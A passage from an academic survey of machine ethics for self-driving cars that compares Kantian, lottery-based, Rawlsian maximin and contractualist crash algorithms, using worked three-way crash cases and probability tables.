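Kleingeld then separates the action from the reasoning behind it. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper still acts as duty requires. Similarly, if diverting is permissible in the Loop case, it is permissible for Tili too, even though her principle is bad. Pushing the man off the footbridge is impermissible because nobody could do it on an acceptable principle.

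This would help a regulator who cannot discover why a company chose its crash policy, because the regulator would need to ask only whether anyone could adopt the policy without using people. In the three-way case, someone could choose any of the manoeuvres without using the people it kills. Kleingeld points out that this does not show that a manoeuvre is permissible, because Kant also requires us to promote people as ends. She thinks Manuela's reasoning has a good chance of meeting Kant's other requirements, and she doubts that killing one person is worse than letting five die when nobody is used, but she does not try to prove either point.

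### Rights that the law must settle

*Rightful Machines* (Wright 2022) draws its content from Kant's philosophy of law. It argues that designers should program what Kant called duties of right before they attempt duties of virtue. Duties of right are enforceable by others and concern only outward conduct. A person who keeps a contract has fulfilled such a duty, whether out of honesty or fear of a lawsuit. Duties of virtue, such as helping others, are not enforceable, because people can reasonably disagree about what they require in a particular case.

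Duties of right suit machines because nobody has to attribute a maxim or a motive to the software. They can also be more precise. Wright cites a Minnesota law on helping at the scene of an accident, which is much easier to apply than a general duty to be helpful. Wright would not let a car follow popular opinion instead. Many participants in the Moral Machine experiment preferred to spare people of higher status, and programming a car to act on this preference would fail to respect people as equals.

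Kant held that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. A person's right to use the road therefore has no definite limits until a law sets them in relation to everyone else's rights. No private person has the authority to set these limits for others, even with the best intentions, so people need public institutions to make laws, enforce them and settle disputes. Because the resulting system of rights must be consistent, Wright leans towards a logic of belief revision, in which every correction is an explicit change to a rule. A logic of defaults may instead leave conflicting rules in place and rank them elsewhere.

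The footbridge case is easy on this account because the law already gives the heavy man a right not to die for the benefit of others, and that right takes priority over the duty to save the five, which is a duty of virtue. The trolley driver's case is harder. Drivers have a legal duty to drive safely, so hitting either the five people ahead or the one person on the other track would violate a duty of right. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of contradictory duties, so Wright concludes that neither duty is rightfully enforceable until the law settles which prevails.

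Wright thinks the law may settle the matter in more than one way. American states differ on whether an injured person who was partly at fault can recover damages, and each state's rule is binding there. Where there is no such rule, Wright suggests minimising the number of rights violations as a fallback. In the three-way case, this means going left or right, since either violates one person's right and going straight violates four. But Wright observes that justice normally forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good, so the person the car hits could still complain of being wronged. The fallback is a borrowed ethical principle and does not follow from Kant's theory of right.

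The 2019 conference paper *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* had already made the same proposal for self-driving cars, also grounding the solution in justice rather than ethics. In practice, the proposal would move the decision from manufacturers to legislatures. Germany's legislature partly made that decision in its 2021 act on autonomous driving, which requires systems to reduce harm without weighting lives by personal characteristics. This requirement counts against going straight but leaves open the choice between left and right.

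A lone pedestrian's family might more readily accept a law made in everyone's name than a company's decision. But the theory gives legislators little help in deciding how to vote. It would exclude a law that sent cars towards people of low status, because such a law denies their equality, though it would apparently allow a law that protected bystanders, one that protected passengers or one that kept every car in its lane.

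### Leaving the trolley on its course

In a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Hyeongjoo Kim and Dieter Schönecker (2022), Elke Schmidt argues that Kant's moral theory already settles the matter and that he would have left the trolley on its course. On her reading, the duty not to kill an innocent person is strict, or "narrow", while the duty to save people is only wide, so someone who can save five people only by killing another must let the five die. The two duties do not really conflict, because the wide duty never required this particular rescue.

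Schmidt compares the programmer of a self-driving car to a bystander at a switch, who did not set the trolley moving, but she thinks that comparing the programmer to the trolley's driver would ultimately make no difference. She argues that a driver who stays on course does not kill the five people ahead in a morally relevant way, because he does not want them to die, he is not to blame for the danger, and his only alternative is forbidden. She likens him to a careful motorist who cannot avoid a boy cycling suddenly into the road. But someone who diverts the trolley does kill the man on the side track, even without wanting his death.

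Schmidt argues that Kant would agree, citing Kant's discussion of a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Kant thought that courts could not punish the man but that he still acted wrongly. If one may not kill an innocent person to save one's own life, it is hard to see how Kant could permit killing one to save five strangers.

On Schmidt's reading, the car in the three-way case would keep going straight, because going left would kill the lone pedestrian and going right would kill the passenger. It would do the same if there were forty pedestrians ahead.

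The weak point is the claim that the driver does not kill the five. Schmidt defends it partly by saying that the driver has no permissible alternative, but whether diverting is permissible is the question at issue. If staying on course is also a killing, both options violate a narrow duty, and the distinction between narrow and wide duties does not settle which is permissible. Wright compares the driver to a motorist who sees five people stranded in the lane ahead, could safely change lanes, and drives into them anyway. This motorist has clearly done more than fail to rescue them. Schmidt could answer that the cases differ because the motorist has a free lane and so has no excuse for not helping. Still, a carmaker whose software controls the steering and speed until impact seems closer to Wright's motorist than to one who had no time to react.

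### Kahn's survey of Kantian answers

Kleingeld and Schmidt both start from Kant but reach very different views of diverting. In *Kantian Trolleyology*, Kahn (2024) rejects both of their accounts, along with those of Paul Guyer, Samuel Kerstein, James Mahon and Allen Wood.

Guyer's view is the closest to utilitarianism. He argues that treating humanity as an end may require us to preserve as many people as possible, and cites Kant's suggestion that the Roman statesman Cato might have been right to kill himself to inspire others to defend their freedom. Kahn objects that the passage comes from students' lecture notes and could plausibly mean that Cato killed himself to avoid being used as an example to make the Romans submit. A more serious problem is that Guyer's principle would permit pushing the man off the footbridge. Guyer could add that we should save the most people only when this does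 not use anyone merely as a means, but Kahn replies that Guyer would then have to forbid diverting in the Loop case.

That reply matters much less to a carmaker than to a philosopher who wants to explain all of Thomson's judgements, because a crash would resemble the Loop case only if the car needed to hit somebody in order to stop. Guyer's amended principle is also close to the combination of the narrower test and the meritorious principle in Lindner and Bentzen's program.

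Kahn makes two objections to Kleingeld. First, he argues that if consent were central to the mere-means principle, it should play a large part in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant works out particular duties, but he does not find that it does. Second, he thinks her explanation of the footbridge case also applies to the Loop case. In both cases, the five survive only if the heavy man stops the trolley, so stipulating that Manuela does not use him assumes what Kleingeld has to prove. Schmidt agrees, and points out that one could also describe the footbridge case without calling the man a means: either five people die, or I push this man and only he dies.

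Kleingeld can answer the first point with passages she cites from the *Metaphysics of Morals*, in which Kant requires consent for using another person's property or powers. On the second, she could say that Schmidt's description leaves out why anyone would consider pushing this particular man. He is considered only because he is heavy enough to stop a trolley, whereas the man on the looped track is on one of the two available routes. This difference seems real, but it would be hard to write into software or a regulation.

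Kerstein, by contrast, accepts that diverting is wrong in the Loop case but holds that the mere-means principle does not make it wrong in the ordinary case. Kahn, following Kleingeld, objects that this gives a stretch of track beyond the victim more moral importance than it could plausibly have.

Mahon, like Schmidt, would never divert the trolley. He adds that diverting infringes the right to life of the person on the side track, while letting the five die infringes nobody's rights. Kahn objects that neither derives this answer from the mere-means principle. Schmidt concedes that diverting does not use the man on the side track as an instrument, but says it fails to respect his dignity because it breaks the duty not to kill him. Kahn finds this circular, since Schmidt has to establish that such a duty exists. Schmidt can reasonably reply that Kant's ethics contains more than the mere-means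 principle, and that Kant called it an "unconditional duty" not to take the life of someone who poses no threat. This supports her interpretation of Kant, but it gives a reader who doubts the duty no further reason to accept it.

Kahn also doubts that Schmidt's and Mahon's approaches would help much with a case in which you had put the five people on the track yourself and set the trolley moving. A carmaker's position is closer to this case than to the original trolley problem, because the company put the car on the road, though it did not put the pedestrians there.

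Wood rejects most trolley cases because they leave out the law and the uncertainty that surround real decisions. He also argues that a Kantian should derive principles from reason, not from people's reactions to examples. Kahn thinks Wood is right about Kant, but suggests that such cases might still help refine general duties, which depend partly on facts about human beings.

Kahn's own view is that a kind of action is permissible if people generally perform it on acceptable maxims. To assess diverting a trolley, we would have to know which maxims people would act on in that emergency. Some would act from habit or panic, and many would not know how to work the switch, so Kahn doubts that trolley cases can teach us much. These doubts apply less to carmakers, which adopt a policy deliberately, months or years ahead, and know what the steering can do. But we would still have to find out which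 maxims carmakers generally act on, and these may differ from one company to another.

### Giving each person a share of the odds

Lindner and Bentzen's program and Wright's fallback both count people as their last step. Tobey Scharding, who devised the case that the three-way case is based on, objects that killing a smaller group solely because it is smaller disregards the humanity of its members. Scharding proposes a weighted lottery, in which the car chooses at random but is more likely to choose options that save more people.

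In the CERTAIN version, each of the six people holds a one-sixth share of the decision. Each person would survive two of the three manoeuvres, so each share splits into two twelfths, one for each of those manoeuvres.

| Whose shares | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pedestrians ahead | 0 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Lone pedestrian | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Passenger | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Chance of the manoeuvre | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

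The expected number of deaths is (1/6 × 4) + (5/12 × 1) + (5/12 × 1) = 1.5. An equal lottery, which gives each manoeuvre a one-third chance, would lead to (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2 deaths on average. The harm-minimising rule leads to one. The procedures also distribute the risk of death differently:

| Procedure | Each pedestrian ahead | Lone pedestrian | Passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
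| Harm-minimising rule, with a coin toss for the tie | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1.5 |
| Equal lottery | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 |

The weighted lottery respects everyone equally in the sense that each person has the same influence on the odds, but their risks differ. The lone pedestrian and the passenger are each two and a half times as likely to die as any one of the four, only because nobody else shares their position. The lone pedestrian might object that the four have combined their shares against him, which is a form of aggregation even if it affects only the odds. Someone who thinks equal respect requires equal risk should prefer the equal lottery.

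But the equal lottery's odds do not depend on how many people are in danger. If there were 98 pedestrians ahead instead of four, the car would still hit them a third of the time, and the expected toll would be about 33. Each of the extra 94 could fairly complain that their presence had made no difference. Under the weighted lottery, the chance of going straight would fall to one in a hundred and the expected toll would be 1.97. This is a strong reason to prefer the weighted lottery, though it rests on the same concern for numbers that supports the harm-minimising rule.

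The four pedestrians can complain too, because the weighted lottery exposes each of them to a one-in-six risk, whereas they would be safe under the harm-minimising rule. The lottery lowers the risk to the lone pedestrian and the passenger only slightly, from 1/2 to 5/12 each. Over 600 such crashes, it would cause about 300 more deaths than the harm-minimising rule. The lottery helps the lone pedestrian more when the car can only go straight or left. He would then be certain to die under the harm-minimising rule, but would have a one-in-four chance of surviving under the lottery, because his own share and half of the passenger's would count towards going straight.

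A more technical problem is that the odds depend on how the software lists its options. Suppose the planner finds two slightly different ways to swerve left, both of which kill the lone pedestrian. The four people ahead and the passenger now each divide their share among three manoeuvres, two of which go left. The lone pedestrian's risk of death rises from 5/12 to 5/9, although nothing on the road has changed. The designer could avoid this by treating all manoeuvres that kill the same people as one option. That works in the CERTAIN version, but real planners compare many trajectories that each give people slightly different chances of survival, and these do not fall into neat groups.

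Schmidt's argument would exclude both lotteries, because a car that draws lots and then steers into the lone pedestrian has still killed an innocent person. Wright's argument would allow them. If the law may settle a conflict of rights in any way that respects people's equality, a legislature could choose a lottery, and everyone would know the odds before setting out.

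## The Rawlsian procedure: protect whoever would be worst off

The harm-minimising rule and the weighted lottery both depend on how many people each manoeuvre endangers. John Rawls's theory of justice suggests a procedure in which numbers hardly ever matter, because the car compares only the people who would fare worst under each manoeuvre. Rawls argued that people in the original position would use maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", and make the worst place in society as good as possible, since any of them might end up in it.

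Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) applies this reasoning to crashes. The car's software first estimates each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre. Leben then imagines a self-interested person who sees these figures without knowing which of the people he or she is, and adopts Rawls's assumption that this person would use maximin. The algorithm has four steps:

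1. For each manoeuvre, find the lowest survival chance that it gives anyone.
2. Choose the manoeuvre for which this lowest chance is highest.
3. If several manoeuvres tie, mask the tied values and repeat the first two steps with the values that remain.
4. If no values remain and the manoeuvres still tie, choose among them at random.

The first two steps are maximin. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post on Leben's paper, points out that masking and random choice do not come from Rawls. Leben thought masking might be his one original contribution to moral theory, but Keeling (2017) notes in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that philosophers and economists already knew this repeated form of maximin as leximin.

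Leben also goes beyond Rawls by applying the rule to a single emergency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position*, Rawls meant this thought experiment to yield principles for judging political constitutions and economic institutions.

### Four people ahead, or forty

In the RISK version of the three-way case, the first two steps settle the matter.

| Manoeuvre | Who would be worst off | Their survival chance | Expected deaths |
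|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Each of the four pedestrians ahead | 0.40 | 2.42 |
| Left | Lone pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Right | Passenger | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The highest of the three chances is 0.40, so the car drives at the four pedestrians, although this causes about three times as many expected deaths as going left. If each of the four had only a 0.25 chance of surviving, the car would go left, where the lone pedestrian's chance is 0.30.

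The number of people ahead does not affect the car's choice. With forty pedestrians in the road, each with a 0.40 chance of survival, going straight would cause about 24 expected deaths and going left about 1.2. The lowest chance of survival would still be 0.40 if the car went straight and 0.30 if it went left, so it would go straight.

The blog post works through a similar case. A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 5 per cent chance of surviving, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger a 1 per cent chance. Under the algorithm, the car brakes. If the two percentages were reversed, it would swerve.

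Small estimation errors can do far more harm under this rule than under the harm-minimising rule, because two options can be nearly equal for the worst-off person and very unequal for everyone else. If the software estimated the chance of survival for each pedestrian ahead at 0.31 when it was really 0.29, the car would go straight instead of left, and the expected toll would rise from 0.79 to about 2.9.

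The best defence of this result is that it gives priority to the strongest individual complaint. Before the emergency, everyone's chance of survival was about 0.99. Going straight lowers it by 0.59 for each of the four, and going left lowers it by 0.69 for the lone pedestrian, who therefore stands to lose more than any one of the four. The four can outweigh that complaint only by adding theirs together, and the lone pedestrian may ask why their losses should be added when no one person suffers the total.

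Leben accepts that many people will find the result counterintuitive. He replies that it may seem less so to someone who really did not know which person in the crash they would be, and that any rule followed consistently will sometimes give counterintuitive answers. The second reply is true, but it doesn't help in choosing between rules, because some counterintuitive answers are much harder to accept than others.

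### Masking one person or everyone

In the CERTAIN version, every manoeuvre kills someone, so the lowest survival chance is always zero. The outcome then depends on how masking a tied value is defined.

One could mask every zero at once. That would leave only the two people who survive if the car goes straight and the five who survive if it goes left or right, all with a survival chance of 1. The three manoeuvres would tie again, and masking these values too would leave nothing to compare, so the car would pick a manoeuvre at random. This is the equal lottery again, with an expected toll of two deaths.

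Alternatively, one could mask a single zero for each manoeuvre. Going straight would then leave three zeros, while going left or right would leave none. The car would rule out going straight and choose left or right at random, as a harm-minimising car could.

In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), Leben explains that his earlier paper masked all the tied values, a rule he calls Maximin+. He still believes that Rawls would have favoured this rule, but he now prefers to mask one value at a time and reserves the name "leximin" for that. On his account, the random choice in the earlier paper came from masking all the ties. Keeling had instead attributed it to incomplete information about survival chances, and observed that leximin with complete information saves the greater number.

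He changed his mind because Maximin+ can be indifferent between two options even when one is better for somebody and worse for nobody. His example compares payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). Masking every 1 leaves only 2s on both sides, so Maximin+ treats the options as equal, although the second person does better under the first. Similarly, a car following Maximin+ could be as likely to kill all four pedestrians ahead as to brake harder and kill only one, even if braking harder endangered nobody else.

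Leximin avoids this mistake, but the number of people affects its choice only when values tie exactly. Suppose the four pedestrians ahead each have the same 0.30 chance of survival as the lone pedestrian on the left. Leximin sets aside one person from each side, and because three people at 0.30 remain ahead, the car goes left. If the four each had a 0.301 chance, the car would drive at them instead. Exact ties will be rare among estimated probabilities, so in a real car leximin would usually make the same choice as simple maximin.

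A designer could treat close values as ties, but would then have to say how close they must be, which Rawls's theory doesn't specify. With a margin of 0.05, the car in the RISK version would still go straight, but with a margin of 0.10, the four pedestrians ahead would tie with the lone pedestrian and the car would go left.

### Morality as a solution to cooperation

Leben's book adds a defence based on the function of moral intuitions rather than on what anyone would choose in the original position. He argues that these intuitions evolved because they helped self-interested creatures cooperate, and that moral theories are attempts to clarify and extend them. On this view, one can judge a moral theory by whether it helps such creatures cooperate.

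Leben's main test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. In a version he calls repugnant, one player can gain enormously by exploiting the other. The table gives the payoffs to players A and B, along with those of an invented game that exposes a difficulty for Leben.

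| Outcome | Leben's repugnant dilemma | Unequal dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| Only A cheats | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Only B cheats | 0, 1000 | 0, 7 |
| Both cheat | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |

A utilitarian who adds up the payoffs in the repugnant dilemma would have A submit to exploitation, because that produces the highest total, 1,000. Maximin favours cooperation, because its lowest payoff, 2, is the highest minimum. Leben also considers a libertarian rule that forbids only violations of rights. This rule fails in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after a hare takes nothing from the other, so the rule gives neither hunter a reason to cooperate.

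Leben's proof shows that leximin never selects an outcome when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. This is weaker than his claim that leximin produces cooperation in every cooperation game. In the unequal dilemma, both players would do better if both cooperated than if both cheated, but leximin recommends that A cheat while B cooperates, because that outcome has the highest minimum payoff, 3. B ends up worse off than if both had cheated.

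Another part of Leben's theory can fix this. He argues that the rule should compare each person's gain or loss from their earlier position, not simply where they end up. If the players start from mutual cheating, each gains 1 if both cooperate, whereas B loses 2 if only A cheats. Leximin then recommends cooperation.

In crashes, the starting position from which losses are measured matters a great deal. Leben uses the time before the car acts, when everyone was safe, which gives the same ranking as before. If losses were instead measured against what would happen if the car stayed on course, any swerve would leave someone worse off, while going straight would count as no loss to anyone. The car would therefore always go straight, even in the CERTAIN version.

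A more basic difficulty is that an unavoidable crash offers no opportunity for cooperation. No manoeuvre in the three-way case makes everyone better off, and Leben describes moral dilemmas as noncooperative. He extends maximin to them because it works where cooperation is possible. But a mixed rule that applied maximin in cooperation games and minimised expected deaths in crashes would pass every test that Leben sets. He would presumably object that the mixed rule is less unified, which is a reason to prefer maximin, though perhaps not a strong enough one to justify driving at forty people.

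### Harsanyi's gamble

The economist John Harsanyi accepted something like Rawls's original position but thought it led to utilitarianism. He argued that a rational person who was equally likely to be anyone would maximise the average outcome. In the RISK version, this person would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving if the car went straight, 87 per cent if it went left and 86 per cent if it went right, and so would choose left. Such a person would always agree with the harm-minimising rule, because the average survival chance is highest where expected deaths are lowest.

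Leben illustrates the dispute with two ways of distributing goods among six people. In the first, everyone gets 10. In the second, one person gets 120 and the others get nothing. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would get 10 on average from the first and 20 from the second, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours the second. Maximin favours the first, because its worst-off person gets 10 rather than nothing. Leben grants that Harsanyi would be right if the choosers knew how many people were in each position.

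Leben denies that they know this. Under what he calls a "thick" veil of ignorance, the choosers know that going straight would leave someone with a 0.40 chance of surviving, but not whether one person or millions would face that chance. They cannot calculate their own chances, so Leben thinks maximin is the safe choice. He also thinks hiding the numbers makes people more impartial. If you knew that only one person in fifty was paralysed, you might give that person's needs little weight, since you would probably be someone else.

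Withholding the number of people at risk is hard to justify for a crash. The veil is meant to stop people from favouring themselves, and someone who knows that four people are in the road still doesn't know whether they are one of the four. The software has also already counted the pedestrians, so the designers would be discarding information that affects how many people die.

Leben also does not keep the numbers hidden consistently. In the 2017 paper, he defended masking by saying that the choosers have an equal chance of being the next-lowest person, which is very close to the premise Harsanyi needs. Applying leximin also requires knowing how many people share the lowest value. Leben defends counting them by saying that equal suffering is worse when more people undergo it, whoever one turns out to be. But if four deaths are worse than one when everybody's chances are equal, it is hard to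 see why the other three should stop mattering when the chances differ by one percentage point.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) thinks maximin suits people who have good reason to distrust probability estimates, who care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and who would risk intolerable results by choosing any other way. He does not recommend it for every choice under uncertainty.

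Crashes do not fit these conditions well. Leben's algorithm relies on estimated probabilities of survival, so a designer who uses it must largely trust those estimates. In the RISK version, it secures a minimum 40 per cent chance of survival, and anyone would care a great deal about raising that to 99 per cent. The other manoeuvres could leave someone in an intolerable position, but so could going straight. In the CERTAIN version, maximin guarantees nothing, because somebody dies whatever the car does.

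Other writers have reached different rules from similar ideas. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* discusses a contract that leads to minimising harm, while *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) derives a principle from Rawls that differences in safety should benefit those most at risk.

### Keeling's objections

Keeling's critique draws on the axioms that decision theorists use to define rational preference. One of them, the Archimedean property, concerns three prospects, of which *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*. A rational person would give up a guaranteed *B* for a gamble that almost certainly yields *A* and has some sufficiently small probability ε of yielding *C*. Applied to Leben's algorithm, the argument runs as follows:

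1. The people in the original position are rational and self-interested.
2. The preferences of rational people have the Archimedean property.
3. Maximin violates this property. However small ε is, the worst result of the gamble is *C*, so someone using maximin always prefers *B*.
4. The people in the original position would therefore not use maximin.

Suppose a thousand pedestrians are ahead in the RISK version. Someone equally likely to be anyone involved has about one chance in a thousand of being the lone pedestrian. If the car goes left, this person almost certainly has a 0.99 chance of surviving, with a tiny risk of having only a 0.30 chance. If it goes straight, they almost certainly have a 0.40 chance. A person using maximin prefers to go straight, which seems a very poor choice for someone who cares only about staying alive.

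Leben accepts the first premise. A follower of Rawls could reject the second by holding that some outcomes are so bad that no gain justifies any risk of them. But people routinely take small risks of death for ordinary benefits. Leben mentions that 210 of the three billion people who flew on commercial flights in 2013 were killed, a risk that most passengers willingly accept for convenience. Even if some outcomes were that bad, this would justify going straight only if the line fell between a 40 per cent and a 30 per cent chance of survival, and there is no important difference between those two figures.

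The thick veil could help against the third premise, because choosers who do not know how many people are in each position cannot put a value on ε and so never face the gamble in this form. Keeling's argument, like Harsanyi's, is therefore decisive only if the choosers know the numbers. The case for hiding the numbers is weak, so both arguments seem to succeed.

Keeling also doubts that a *probability* of survival counts as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want. Survival itself clearly belongs on Leben's list of these goods, which consists of life, health, opportunity and essential resources. But the people in Leben's original position choose among gambles for a primary good, whereas Rawls's rule concerns the distribution of the goods themselves.

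This distinction can change where the car goes. Suppose maximin applies to what actually happens to people, counting life as 1 and death as 0. The minimum is 1 if everyone lives and 0 if anyone dies, so maximising the expected minimum means choosing the manoeuvre most likely to leave everyone alive. If each person's survival is independent of the others', that probability is about 3 per cent for going straight, 27 per cent for going left and 19 per cent for going right. The car should therefore go left, whereas it should go straight if maximin applies to each person's chance of survival. Leben could reply that a car can distribute only chances, because nobody knows beforehand who will live. That is true, but it does not show that the person with the lowest chance matters most.

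### What puts someone at the bottom

Leben would let the car consider a person's age and size, because these affect survival, but not occupation, race or religion. In his book, he also lets people correct the values a machine assigns to their interests, though he accepts that a car about to crash has no time to consult them.

Leben is more hesitant about counting the years a person has left. Critics of the 2017 paper might object that survival chances are an incomplete measure because the young have more to lose. Leben replied that a designer could include quality-adjusted life years. In the book, he says someone in the original position might favour this, but he worries that it comes close to ranking people by social value.

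Combining life-years with maximin can oddly make the choice depend only on the person with the fewest years to live, ignoring the danger to everyone else. Suppose again that the lone pedestrian is a child with 70 years to live, the passenger has 10 years and each of the four has 40. Multiplying these figures by the survival chances gives the passenger 9.9 expected years if the car goes straight, 9.5 if it goes left and 2 if it goes right. The passenger is the worst-off person in all three cases, so the car goes straight, although this gains the passenger only 0.4 expected years over going left.

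If the car compares losses instead, each of the four would lose about 24 years if it went straight, the child about 48 if it went left, and the passenger about 8 if it went right. The car therefore goes right. Because the old have few years left, the car protects them when it compares final positions and sacrifices them when it compares losses.

### A reward for being fragile

Maximin can favor the person least likely to survive a collision. In the RISK version, the passenger is safe partly because hitting the truck would be so dangerous. If a stronger car raised the passenger's chance of surviving that collision from 0.20 to 0.45, hitting the truck would become the option with the highest minimum chance of survival. The car would then hit the truck, and the passenger's chance of surviving the emergency would fall from 0.99 to 0.45, though expected deaths would also fall, to about 0.6.

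Leben replies that such dilemmas are too rare for people to give up helmets or buy weaker cars because of them. He compares doing so to refusing to wear a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people. This prediction about behaviour is as convincing here as it was for the harm-minimising rule.

Leben's answer to the charge of unfairness is less successful. He denies that the car "targets" or "punishes" careful people, because its programmers aim to protect whoever would be worst off and do not intend to harm anyone. But a motorcyclist who is hit because they wore a helmet can object that the precaution led the car to hit them, even if nobody meant them harm. Leben adds that if leximin is the best procedure from the original position, its results are fair by definition. That reply can persuade only people who already accept that the original position leads to leximin, which Harsanyi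 and Keeling dispute.

### Building the rule into a car

A car must steer continuously as well as choose among three manoeuvres. Leben proposes treating the road as a landscape that the car rolls down like a marble. The destination is a hollow, and each possible collision is a hill whose height represents the risk to the person it would endanger most. The software would estimate that risk from the speed and angle of impact and the person's protection, age and size.

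The software adds the pull of the destination to the push of the hills, so a strong enough pull could carry the car over a hill. Leben accepts this as a consequence of a theory that starts from self-interest. For a car, it would mean that reaching the destination could outweigh somebody's safety, so a designer would have to limit the strength of the pull. Geisslinger and colleagues use maximin more cautiously, as one of several criteria in their planner.

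Leben predicts that a utilitarian algorithm would cause fewer collisions in total, while a Rawlsian one might cause fewer fatal collisions, and he suggests testing this in large simulations. The prediction about fatal collisions is doubtful, because no rule can lead to fewer expected deaths in a given emergency than one that minimises them. The Rawlsian algorithm could cause fewer deaths only if it led to fewer emergencies, or if the utilitarian one accepted extra deaths to prevent many lesser injuries.

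Researchers have also tested a Rawlsian deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring, in a driving simulator. What it learns depends on how its designers define the reward. In the RISK version, a network would learn to go straight if it were rewarded according to the lowest survival chance, but to go left if it were rewarded only when everyone in the simulated crash survived.

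## Other contracts: self-interest, individual claims and public reason

Leben's bargainers care only about themselves and do not know who they are or how many people share each position. Other contract theories change these terms, which changes the car's choice. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller imagine car buyers who look after their own safety and know the odds. Scanlon lets people know exactly who they are but limits the objections they may raise. In his later work, Rawls described citizens who disagree about morality and look for rules they can justify from what they share.

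### Buyers who look after themselves

A carmaker could avoid choosing a rule by letting each owner choose one. In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) mentions a proposal by Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues for an "ethical knob" that the car's user could turn to their preferred setting. Gogoll and Müller (2017) compared a personal ethics setting with a mandatory one. They argued that people would be safer with the mandatory setting and concluded that even selfish people should want it.

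Pan's *Autonomous cars* (2022), a set of slides on their argument, gives an example with three people and two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths and a mandatory harm-minimising setting to 1. These figures follow if one car carries two people and the other carries one, only one car's occupants can survive, and either car is equally likely to determine which. If each person is also equally likely to be the one travelling alone, the individual risks of death are as follows:

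| Your setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects their own car |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect your own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Your setting affects your own risk only when you are alone and your car determines the outcome, which happens one time in six. In that case a protective setting saves you and kills the other two, so it lowers your risk by 1/6 whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 1/2, compared with 1/3 if everyone minimises harm. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which minimising harm counts as cooperating.

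*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* reports that Gogoll and Müller expect even moral owners to switch to protective settings, because many would accept a sacrifice only if others did too. A promise to cooperate would not help, since each owner would still gain by secretly changing the setting. Self-interested owners therefore have a reason to want a law that binds them all.

Gogoll and Müller then ask which rule the law should impose. Because nobody can know their position in a future crash, Gogoll and Müller assume that each person should expect to occupy any position with equal probability. On that assumption, the harm-minimising rule gives everyone the best chance of survival. Harsanyi's calculation is the same, but he used people's ignorance of their position to make the choice fair, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat that ignorance as a fact about car buyers.

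This gives a carmaker a justification to offer a victim's family. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2015) argues that whether a safety measure is in someone's interest depends on the risks beforehand, not on who is eventually hurt. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than sailing, a friend who recommends flying gives good advice even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a rule that leads to someone's death may still have been the best rule for that person when lawmakers adopted it.

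The argument leaves room for some personal choice. Nyholm suggests letting owners be more altruistic than the law requires. An owner travelling alone who did this would increase only their own risk, so the prisoner's dilemma would not return. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* also looks for a compromise, in which the law mandates default settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* defends having no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory.

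A similar bargain can even support personal settings. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a study of attitudes in Britain and Japan, accepts that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose the policy that saves the most lives. But if any mandatory setting puts off some buyers, letting owners choose may save the most lives. Gogoll and Müller's conclusion therefore holds only if selfish settings would lead to more deaths than lost sales would.

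### When people do not share the same risks

Nobody actually has an equal chance of being in every position. Some people ride every day, while others walk because they cannot afford a car. The table shows the chance of surviving the RISK version for three such bargainers.

| Bargainer | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the passenger | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Equally likely to be any of the six | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
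| Equally likely to be any of the five pedestrians | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The passenger would vote to go straight, the pedestrian to go right, and someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people to go left. Someone prefers left to right only if their chance of being the passenger is above about 16 per cent. An equal chance is just under 17 per cent, so people only slightly less likely to be the passenger would vote to go right, against the harm-minimising rule. People who were the passenger more than about 89 per cent of the time would vote to go straight, towards the four pedestrians.

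Real people may be less selfish than these bargainers. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports an experiment in which people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who imagined being the pedestrian. Most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger. But Gogoll and Müller wanted an argument that did not depend on people being unselfish.

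*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, by Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, rejects the bargain for a deeper reason, comparing it with John Harris's "survival lottery". Harris imagines that doctors can transplant any organ. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person for the organs. Joining the lottery would improve everyone's chance of a long life, so Gogoll and Müller's reasoning seems to support it. Hübner and White think the lottery is plainly wrong, and that the reasoning must therefore leave something out.

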